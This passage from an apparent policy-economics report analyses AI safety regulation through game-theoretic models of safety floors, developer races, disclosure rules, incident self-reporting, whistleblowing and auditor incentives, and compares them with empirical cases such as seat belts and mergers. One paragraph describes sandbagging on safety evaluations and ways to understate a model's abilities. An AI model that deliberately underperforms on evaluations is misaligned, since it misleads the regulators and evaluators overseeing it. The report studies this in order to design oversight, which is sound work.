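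Both models also assume perfect enforcement. Under that assumption, Laufer and colleagues' floor of 0.49 lowers the product's safety only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. But if the developer expects a 50% chance that its customer will ignore the floor without penalty, it does best by delivering 0.125, half its usual amount. A customer that complies then raises the product's safety to 0.49, while one that doesn't adds its usual 0.25, for a total of 0.375. The average is about 0.43, so patchy enforcement makes the rule considerably more harmful than full enforcement would (author's own calculation). The developer cuts back because its customer might comply, but a customer that ignores the floor doesn't make up the shortfall. New York's record with its hiring law suggests that enforcement can easily be this patchy.

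A minimum safety requirement for developers can also make products less safe if it is poorly enforced. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms know how much safety work the developer has done. If they can't see it, they may assume the developer has met the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires the developer to deliver a safety level of 6, so a downstream agency with a target of 10 adds 4. If the developer secretly delivers only 2, the product ends up at 6. Without the law, an agency that expected 2 would have added 8 and reached 10 (author's own calculation).

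### When developers race each other

Neither supply-chain model is a good guide to catastrophes. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and both main analyses include only one developer. Other researchers have modelled competition among developers, in which the danger comes from the rush to be first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

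The result depends on three numbers: the number of teams (*n*), the importance of ability (*μ*, the top of the range of possible abilities), and a team's hostility to its rivals (*e*). An *e* of 0 means that a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 means that it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each team weighs a small cut in safety, *ε*, as follows. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *s* × *e* × *ε* ÷ *μ*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε* ÷ *n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

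*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller

With *μ* = 2 and maximum hostility, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the hostility raises the five teams' safety level to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 20% (author's calculation from the paper's formula).

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model rises as teams know more about each other's ability. With two teams and the same values, there is no risk when nobody knows any team's ability. The risk rises to 33% when each team knows only its own ability, and to 42% when everybody knows everyone's (author's own calculation). A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

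This matters for the American state laws because they rely on disclosure. By this logic, a rule that revealed how far each developer had got could make a race more dangerous. However, the laws also require developers to publish their safety plans, which might reassure rivals enough that they could slow down. The model includes neither this effect nor a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information is sometimes safer than private information when hostility is low, so the result doesn't justify secrecy in general.

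In the version in which nobody knows any team's ability, adding a legal safety floor of 0.7 for all five teams would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 30%. Each team would still have a one in five chance of winning. A floor of 0.3 would change nothing, because the teams already choose 0.4 (author's own calculation). This matches the supply-chain models, in which a floor on developers does not make AI less safe. But the calculation assumes that the rule covers every team, including foreign ones.

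In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulating a race does more good than harm. In their model, developers move through a number of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions at each step. An unsafe one doesn't, and it moves *s* times as fast, but it may lose everything it has earned in an accident, which happens with probability *p* if it is always unsafe. The model uses *evolutionary game theory*, so developers tend to copy whichever behavior has been earning the most instead of calculating an equilibrium.

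When the prize is close, two comparisons decide the outcome. The first asks whether developers would be better off if all of them were safe. All being unsafe gets them to the prize *s* times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Being safe together is therefore better if 1 is greater than *s* × (1 − *p*), or:

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *s*

The second comparison asks whether safe behavior will spread. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, so the temptation is greater and the risk has to be higher to outweigh it:

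*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × *s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of an accident | What developers do | Effect of enforcing safety, according to Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Behave safely | None |
| 33% to 78% | Behave unsafely, although all would gain if all were safe | Helps |
| Below 33% | Behave unsafely, and gain from it | May do harm by slowing progress |

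Regulation is "harmful" here when developers lose more from the delay than they gain from the extra safety. This differs from backfiring, because a rule that forces developers to be safe when the risk is 20% is harmful in this sense but still prevents accidents. The calculation counts only the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also consider accidents that hurt rival developers and get the same results, but they still leave out the public. If each accident also caused outsiders a loss equal to what the developer would have earned, the 33% threshold would fall to about 17% (author's own calculation), and the zone in which regulation seems harmful would be half as wide.

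When the prize is far away, safe behavior spreads more easily, because developers care more about their steady earnings at each step, which an accident would wipe out. Han and colleagues find that some developers may then be so cautious that encouraging risk would raise their average earnings. A lawmaker would need to know how close the prize is, but experts disagree widely about that.

The model also includes a simple form of imperfect enforcement. At each step, the regulator has some chance of catching an unsafe developer, which then loses its earnings from that step. Neither threshold for a short race depends on this chance. In one example, the prize is worth 10,000 over 100 steps, or 100 a step, while ordinary earnings are only 4 a step. Occasionally losing 4 will not deter a developer that expects to win 10,000. By the same logic, a small fine would do little to slow a real race for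 a very large prize.

A recent extension, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), replaces the regulator with the press. In its model, users decide whether to adopt an AI product, and they can pay to follow a news outlet that investigates developers. Safe development spreads only if the reports are accurate enough and neither following the news nor making products safe costs too much. Suppose all users follow an outlet that is right with probability *q*. A safe developer then wins a user with probability *q*, and an unsafe developer does so with probability 1 − *q*. If safety costs 30% of what a developer earns from adoption, being safe is more profitable only when *q* is above 65% (author's own calculation from the paper's payoffs). The same calculation might apply to a disclosure law, which also works only if people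 can trust what they read.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the race models mostly assume a winner-takes-all contest, although AI development need not work like that. Several leading developers already sell similar products. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, developers have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Newer papers still model two rivals but let them slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets two states choose between racing and pausing, and identifies how much harm an uncontrolled AI would have to cause for a pause to serve their own interests. Both results again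 depend on pay-offs that nobody has measured. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on behavior. Participants who were behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### What a simplified model can establish

A model can show that an effect is possible and how it would come about. Laufer and colleagues' model gives an example of a minimum standard making a product less safe even though everyone obeys it. That one example is enough to refute the assumption that this could never happen, which a lawmaker might have made before the model was published.

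The size of the effect depends on numbers the modeller chose, and the model can't show how often real rules backfire. The share of floors that backfired in the computer trials by Laufer and colleagues is not the chance that a real law would backfire, because legislatures don't choose floors at random from a grid.

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how far one can reason from such models to the real world. The economist Robert Sugden took a fairly generous view in *Credible Worlds* (2000), arguing that a model describes an imaginary world and that we reason from it to the real one much as we might reason from one city to another. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how people behave. The backfiring model has some credibility by this standard, because it is easy to believe that a company would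 spend less on safety if the law forced its customers to do the safety work.

Tsoy's model is also credible, but it makes a different prediction. It is just as easy to believe that a travel agency would test a poor chatbot more thoroughly than a good one. Both models are worth taking seriously because they are credible, but we can't use credibility to choose between them.

In *Chameleons* (2014), Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, describes models that influence policy despite resting on doubtful assumptions. Their defenders present the conclusions as if they applied to the real world until somebody challenges the assumptions, then reply that the model was only meant to explore an idea. Pfleiderer points out that a skilled modeller can find assumptions that lead to almost any result, so deriving a conclusion from a model is not in itself evidence for it. He recommends checking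 the assumptions against what we already know about the world before taking the conclusion seriously.

Laufer and colleagues don't fit this description, since they call their findings existence results. But a lobbyist could easily turn the paper into a chameleon by telling legislators that "research shows weak AI rules backfire" and leaving out the revenue share, the fixed addition and the perfect enforcement. The claim in the paper's summary that the effect persists "across a wide range of settings" makes this easier. Those settings vary the costs and the split of revenue, but in all of them the developer earns a share of revenue and leaves the cost of extra safety work to its customer.

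One reply to both views is to rely less on any single model. In *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (2009), a response to Sugden, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Aki Lehtinen argue that a model's world needn't be credible as a whole, as long as the result comes from the assumptions about how things really work and not from those the modeller added for convenience. Modellers can test this by changing the convenient assumptions and checking whether the result still holds. The backfiring result still holds when the costs and the split of revenue change, but not when the way the developer earns its money changes. The assumption about how the developer earns its money therefore deserves the closest check against real contracts.

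Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object, in *Buyer Beware* (2011), that models can give the same result because they share a mistake. The robust predictions here are vulnerable to this objection. Tsoy assumes, as do Laufer and colleagues, that downstream firms can see exactly how safe the developer's model is, which in practice even the developer may not know. This assumption is partly why an upstream floor looks harmless in both papers.

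## How rules change what regulators are able to learn

Safety rules can affect what developers learn about their own models and what they tell regulators. A developer that must publish every bad result has less reason to look for one, and a company that is fined for each accident it reports has a reason not to report them. A rule can therefore improve firms' conduct while damaging the evidence regulators receive, or the reverse. This matters for AI because much of the evidence comes from developers. They know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they disclose only part of this information.

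### Tests that firms would rather not run

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare two rules for products whose risks are at first unknown even to their makers. A company can pay for a test that reveals the risk. It must publish the result under mandatory disclosure, but can withhold a bad result under voluntary disclosure. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better for buyers if companies have the same information under both rules, but the choice of rule also affects how much information companies try to get.

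Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe, with an expected harm of 0 to each buyer, or dangerous, with an expected harm of 6. Buyers pay less for a product that may hurt them, so the company's profit is (10 − the harm buyers expect)². The company earns 100 if buyers know the product is safe and 16 if they know it is dangerous. If they know only that the odds are even, they expect a harm of 3 and the company earns 49. A test costs 20 for half of the companies and 50 for the other half.

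Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns either 100 or 16, which averages 58, while a company that doesn't test earns 49. Testing adds only 9 on average, which is less than the test costs, so no company tests.

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result. In equilibrium, companies with cheap tests run them, and half of them get a good result and publish it. Of the companies that stay silent, a third are hiding a bad result and the rest never tested. Buyers therefore expect a harm of 4 from a silent company, and the company earns 36 (author's own calculation, using the model's logic).

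| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Profit after a bad result | 16 | 36 |
| Average profit with a test | 58 | 68 |
| Profit without a test | 49 | 36 |
| Value of the test | 9 | 32 |

Voluntary disclosure makes the test more valuable to a company because the company can hide a bad result, and because buyers are more suspicious of a company that reports no result. The public learns that a quarter of the products are safe, whereas under mandatory disclosure it learns nothing about any of them.

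More testing doesn't necessarily leave the public better off. Under voluntary disclosure, a quarter of the products are dangerous, and their makers knowingly sell them. Profits plus buyers' gains, minus the cost of the tests, come to 73.5 per product under mandatory disclosure and 68 under voluntary disclosure (author's own calculation). Mandatory disclosure is therefore slightly better in this example, even though it stops all testing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, and they found no simple way to tell which will be.

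The selective silence in the model also occurs in practice. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research on food labels, where makers of better products disclosed voluntarily, while makers of worse ones often did not. The paper predicts that AI developers will be selective about which benchmark results they publish.

A bad test result may reduce an AI developer's sales, and under many safety frameworks the developer must also add safeguards if the test finds a dangerous ability. Suppose a test costs $1 million and gives the developer engineering knowledge worth $5 million, but there is a 20% chance that it finds an ability that requires $50 million of safeguards. The developer gains $5 million from testing but expects to pay $1 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $11 million, so it does better not to test (author's own calculation).

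A developer could also test its model badly. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model does worse on a safety evaluation than it could. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, points out that developers can have a reason to understate a model's abilities to meet regulatory standards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as putting little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leaving key results out of the report.

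*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, describes a dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI argued that certain safeguards applied only to a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. On that reading, the safeguards could remain off until the company had such an evaluation. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, replied that the framework was not ambiguous on this point. California's SB 53 makes such wording more important because it holds developers to the frameworks they publish.

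One remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but they don't have to test them with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, which would widen with each new generation of models.

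A government could instead require the $50 million of safeguards on every model above a certain size unless a test shows that the model doesn't need them. The test would then have an 80% chance of saving the developer $50 million, so the developer would want to run it, but would also have an even stronger reason to choose an easy one. The regulator would have to control the test's design and pay people who understand it, and developers of harmless models would bear the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

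A third option is *strict liability*, under which a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that it then no longer matters which of the two disclosure rules applies. Buyers know they will be compensated, so a bad test result doesn't put them off, and the company still has a reason to test because it can use the result to predict its own costs. But this works only if the company can afford to pay. An AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer is worth, and the developer would pay nothing for the harm beyond that point.

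### Making it cheaper to own up

A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule when:

chance of detection × penalty > saving from breaking the rule

Suppose a rule requires tests that cost $3 million, and the regulator catches 20% of the developers that skip them. If the fine is $10 million, a developer expects to pay $2 million for skipping the tests, so it skips them. Raising the fine to $20 million raises the expected penalty to $4 million, so the developer runs the tests. Doubling the chance of detection instead would have the same effect.

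Some developers will still break the rule, through mistakes or because the tests cost them more than $3 million. If reporting a breach brings the full $20 million fine, a developer that discovers its own breach is better off staying silent and accepting a 20% chance of being caught. The regulator then learns of only a fifth of the breaches.

Offering immunity to developers that report would bring every breach to light, but no developer would then run the tests for fear of a fine. It could skip them, report itself and pay nothing. A discount avoids this problem (author's own calculation):

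| Fine for a developer that reports itself | What it does after a breach | Expected cost of a breach | Would it run tests costing $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Stays silent | $4 million | Yes |
| $3.9 million | Reports | $3.9 million | Yes |
| Nothing | Reports | Nothing | No |

With the discounted fine, the regulator learns about every breach and the deterrent is almost as strong as before. This is a standard result in the economics of law enforcement, but it requires the regulator to know roughly how likely developers think they are to be caught. If they believed the chance was 10%, staying silent would cost them only $2 million on average, so they would not report a breach and pay a $3.9 million fine.

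The fine may also be a small part of what a developer loses by reporting an incident. The news can drive away customers and give victims evidence for a lawsuit, and a reduced fine prevents neither. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, describes support for *safe harbours*, which protect organisations from certain legal consequences if they disclose a risk early. Participants also wanted to share general findings widely and keep the details for trusted technical bodies. Like immunity, a safe harbour that is too broad gives developers less reason to prevent a danger, because they know they can escape liability by disclosing it. A narrower version could stop the report itself from being used as evidence in court but leave the developer liable for the harm.

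The confidentiality of California's incident reports makes research harder, but it also gives companies less to lose by reporting and may bring in reports that the state would otherwise never receive. However, California's penalty for failing to report is much smaller than the EU's. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

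Suppose that hiding an incident saves a developer $20 million in lost sales and legal costs. California's $1 million fine would not outweigh that saving even if detection were certain. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, which would outweigh it if the chance of detection were above about 3% (author's own calculation). This comparison overstates the difference, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and a cover-up can damage a developer's reputation in either place. Still, California relies much more than Europe on developers wanting to comply.

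Whistleblowers raise the chance that regulators learn of a hidden incident. If 50 employees know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Legal protection that raised each employee's chance to 4% would raise the overall chance to 87% (author's own calculation).

SB 53's own protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, but only when they report breaches of the law. An engineer outside the safety team may therefore be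 better protected in Europe, while a safety researcher worried about a lawful but dangerous project may be better protected in California.

Developers can respond by letting fewer people know. If only five employees learned of the incident, and each had the same 2% chance of disclosing it, the chance that any of them did would be less than 10%. Developers can also write less down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, creating evidence that an opposing lawyer could use in court. Without a duty to keep records, the paper argues, developers have a perverse reason to suppress documentation of dangers. It recommends requiring records that outsiders can examine, so that a missing record is itself a breach. Keeping these records takes staff time, and engineers who expect a regulator to read their notes may write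 them more cautiously.

None of these measures reveals an incident that the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only by searching its own records. A developer that expects to be penalized for whatever it finds has a reason not to search, just as a company in that position has a reason not to test its product. Requiring regular searches would remove that choice, but developers would have to keep and examine very large records of what AI agents do.

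### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Regulators can also use an outside auditor, who is less likely to suppress bad news than the firm. But the firm often chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency gets more work. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the results were unreliable.

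Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly chose about half of them for four reforms, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
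- Independent engineers visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

The other factories kept the old system, and late in the second year the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which showed compliance without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

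The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people. Because the reforms were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing.

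About six months after the last audits, factories under the reformed system also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution.

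The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cleanup happened at the dirtiest factories. The compliance condition explains why. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every factory, but the penalty depended on how far a factory exceeded the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore still had little to fear from an honest report.

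Better evidence cost more. The new fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), not including repeat visits, compared with an average of 24,000 rupees under the old system. But the old fee was too low to cover a full set of measurements at most factories, so some of the readings it paid for were probably invented.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI is a harder case than pollution in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Two honest AI auditors might test for a dangerous ability in different ways and reach different conclusions. Paying them for agreement could encourage both to use the most conventional test, even if a newer one were better.

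In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay auditors of AI. They add private regulators, which act much like auditors, to the race model of Han and colleagues. The government licenses these regulators, and every developer must use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and developers see that choice before deciding whether to be safe.

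Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can fail to make them invest in good tools. In the paper's main example, good tools cost the auditor 1 and catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time, auditors without them catch nobody, and the government pays 1.2 per catch. If developers behave safely only when their auditor has good tools, an auditor that invests catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. Auditors therefore do better not to invest, and developers remain unsafe. A bounty also gives auditors a reason to exaggerate what they find.

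Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives*, in which the government pays every auditor the 1.2 but takes it back if an unsafe developer gets past. An auditor with good tools deters unsafe behaviour, keeps the payment and earns 0.2, while one without them loses the payment and earns nothing, so investing in tools is more profitable. In the paper's simulations, many auditors invest when developers' risks are high, but not all, because once developers have become reliably safe an auditor can save money by letting its tools go out of date.

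Good tools don't always change what developers do. If the rewards for speed are so large that developers stay unsafe anyway, the auditor expects to lose much of the payment and stops investing. Bova and colleagues see this as partly an advantage because, in their model, it stops auditors from slowing developers down when the risk is low enough for speed to be worth it. A government agency with equally good tools would deter more unsafe behaviour, but it would also slow more of the development that is worthwhile in the model. Bova and colleagues find that larger payments become justified if accidents also hurt the public.

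The scheme depends on the government finding out when an auditor has missed something, which the main model takes for granted. Suppose the government discovers only some of the misses. Investing in good tools then pays only if:

chance that the government discovers a miss × payment > cost of good tools

The compliance condition also applies to the auditor. If the government discovers every miss, any payment above 1 is enough. If it discovers one in five, the payment has to be above 5 (author's own derivation). The repeat measurements in Gujarat helped the government discover misses, which probably reduced the accuracy pay needed.

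Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Calling an auditor independent doesn't settle who chooses, pays or checks it. Under Gujarat's old system, the state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. Auditors still reported what their clients wanted. California's new laws on AI auditors rely on similar safeguards. Because an audit there can reduce a developer's liability, developers will have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

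Illinois could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. This would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, since the assigned team might not understand the model or might have recently worked for a rival.

An auditor paid by the state may still depend on the developer for access. In July 2026 some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and researchers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests, and that AI firms might similarly manipulate what they share. It also points out that drug companies must let inspectors into their factories even though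 much of what happens there is confidential. A comparable right to inspect AI models would let a state re-test a sample of audited models without warning. The state would need its own skilled staff to do this, an expense governments may have hoped to avoid by relying on private auditors.

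## How well predictions from incentive models have held up

Researchers in Gujarat tested new incentives for auditors on real factories, but the predictions about AI safety rules have had no such test. In other fields, economists have often compared an incentive model's predictions with what people or firms then did, and those comparisons suggest how far to trust an untested prediction.

### Seat belts and careless driving

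In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made an argument much like the prediction that weak AI safety rules backfire. In both arguments, a rule guarantees some safety and someone responds by taking less care. Peltzman reasoned that drivers who feel safer take more risks. A seat belt protects the person wearing it, but if that person then drives faster, more pedestrians and cyclists may die. A law requiring belts could therefore fail to reduce total deaths, or even increase them.

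Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, tested Peltzman's prediction with American data from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first state belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed by 1997, so Cohen and Einav could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. They counted deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately. A belt law can affect these people only by changing how others drive, so their deaths should have risen if Peltzman was right.

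Some earlier studies had found such a rise, but belts may not have caused it. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can be high in the same places even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. They found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

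The official forecast was wrong in the other direction. The government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. One possible reason for the gap is that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they have fewer crashes, so belts save fewer of them. Cohen and Einav found little evidence that belts made drivers more careless, which could also have explained the gap.

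Peltzman's effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a seat belt. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that suggests belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. People who start wearing belts would therefore need to have 67% to 100% more crashes to be in as much danger as before (author's own calculation). Belted drivers may well take corners a little faster, but few would have twice as many crashes.

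Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on people outside. But in three of four alternative estimates that gave populous states more weight, switching from a weakly enforced belt law to a strictly enforced one was associated with a significant rise in deaths outside cars, so drivers may compensate a little. However, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars in Cohen and Einav's data and 5,000 outside, so deaths outside would have to rise by 35% to 63% to cancel a fall of 5% to 9% inside (author's own calculation).

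The result also bears on the disagreement between Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy. Cohen and Einav mention a more extreme theory by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, in which each driver has a fixed target level of risk and adjusts to stay at it. If drivers did this, belt laws would save nobody, so the evidence counts against the theory. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model have the same kind of fixed target, but a company that measures its chatbot's error rate may keep to a target much more closely than a driver can.

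The backfiring prediction could still be right even though Peltzman's failed. A driver who takes more risks can still be hurt, while the developer in the model by Laufer and colleagues saves money by leaving the work to somebody else. Most drivers probably give little thought to how a belt changes their odds, whereas a developer has lawyers and accountants to work out what a statute allows. Still, the belt studies show that a plausible response can be real but far too small to matter.

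### Why economists model incentives at all

Lawmakers who extrapolate from past behaviour instead of relying on theory can also get the size of an effect wrong, because past behaviour depends on past rules. Suppose developers report 10 incidents a year under a voluntary scheme with no fines, and a government then starts charging them $1 million per reported incident. Extrapolation predicts $10 million a year in fines, but the total will be lower because developers will report fewer incidents when each report costs them $1 million.

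The *Lucas critique*, set out by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that patterns in past data can shift when a rule changes, because people were responding to the old rule. The remedy is to base the prediction on things the new rule doesn't change, such as what a test costs or how much a firm cares about profit. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this requirement *structural invariance* and consider it critical for predicting the effect of an untried policy.

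There is some evidence that incentive models can predict how people will respond to an untested rule. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) describe a company whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the company offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. The economists Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted several models to data from before 1982 and compared the models' forecasts with the number of workers who left. A model in which workers compare the money they would get by leaving now or later was more accurate than a statistical model that extrapolated from earlier departures.

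Incentive models don't always forecast better than purely statistical ones. In another comparison that Todd and Wolpin describe, an incentive model of young men's careers forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

The Lucas critique also applies to incentive models, because their builders can be wrong about what stays the same. The main model of how regulation backfires treats the developer's share of revenue as fixed. If a new law led firms to renegotiate their contracts, that share would change, and the forecast would have the same flaw as one extrapolated from incident reports. Laufer and colleagues were therefore right to add versions with bargaining.

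### Forecasting prices after a merger

Merger control has the longest record of predictions from incentive models. Competition authorities have to decide whether to allow a merger before it happens, because breaking up a merged company later is very costly. To help them decide, economists run a *merger simulation*, an incentive model that predicts how much prices will rise.

Suppose two brands of syrup each cost $3 a bottle to make and sell for $6. If one brand raises its price, some customers leave, and half of those switch to the other brand. While the brands have different owners, these customers are lost. After a merger they still buy from the same company, so it has less to lose by raising prices. If the brands are alike and demand falls in a straight line as prices rise, the merged company raises both prices by:

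price rise = profit margin × *D* ÷ (2 × (1 − *D*))

*D* is the share of departing customers who switch to the other brand, and the profit margin is the share of the price that is profit, here 0.5. The price rises by 25%, to $7.50, if *D* is one half, but by 8% if *D* is one quarter (author's own calculation). The forecast therefore depends heavily on *D*, which economists estimate from past sales.

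The calculation also assumes that each brand had been setting the price most profitable for it alone. This is an assumption about *conduct*, meaning how firms compete. If the two had already been quietly keeping prices high together, a merger would change very little. Data on past prices and sales don't easily show which was the case.

*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters, 2006) found that simulations generally gave inaccurate forecasts of the price changes after five American airline mergers in the 1980s. Weinberg and Hosken (2008), in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, report that Peters's forecasts missed by an average of 11 percentage points with one model of demand and 9 with a more flexible one, although they count six mergers. An earlier version of Peters's paper also covered six and was more favorable to the method, saying that simulation could account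 for a large part of the price changes.

Peters also looked for the cause of the prediction errors by adding post-merger information to the model one piece at a time. Most of the unexplained change came from the airlines, not from passengers, and he concluded that the airlines weren't competing in the way the model assumed. In a master's thesis, *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, Linder (2023) repeated the exercise for three mergers after the 2008 financial crisis and reached much the same conclusion.

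Weinberg and Hosken studied two mergers of household brands, one in motor oil and one in breakfast syrup. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg, 2011) studied Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands, and *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016) tested the method in the Swedish market for painkillers.

| Merger | Predicted price rise | Actual price rise | Source |
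|---|---|---|---|
| Motor oil (Pennzoil and Quaker State) | Usually under 5% | 4% to 8% | Weinberg and Hosken |
| Breakfast syrup (Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth's) | Usually 5% to 20% | None | Weinberg and Hosken |
| Tampons (Procter & Gamble and Tambrands) | About 1% | Several times larger | Weinberg |
| Swedish painkillers | 34% | 42% | *Does Merger Simulation Work?* |

Weinberg and Hosken's simulations ranked the two mergers in the wrong order, so a regulator who relied on them and could stop only one merger would have stopped the harmless one. Changes in customers' tastes explained little of the error. Falling costs couldn't explain it either, since costs would have had to change by an implausible 15% or more. In the published version, *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (2013), Weinberg and Hosken add that some individual simulations came close to the actual price changes.

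The Swedish forecast was much better. The merging firms were the only competitors in the largest part of the market, so it was reasonable to predict a large price rise. Linder notes, though, that the simulation predicted too large a rise for the smaller firm and too small a rise for the firms outside the merger.

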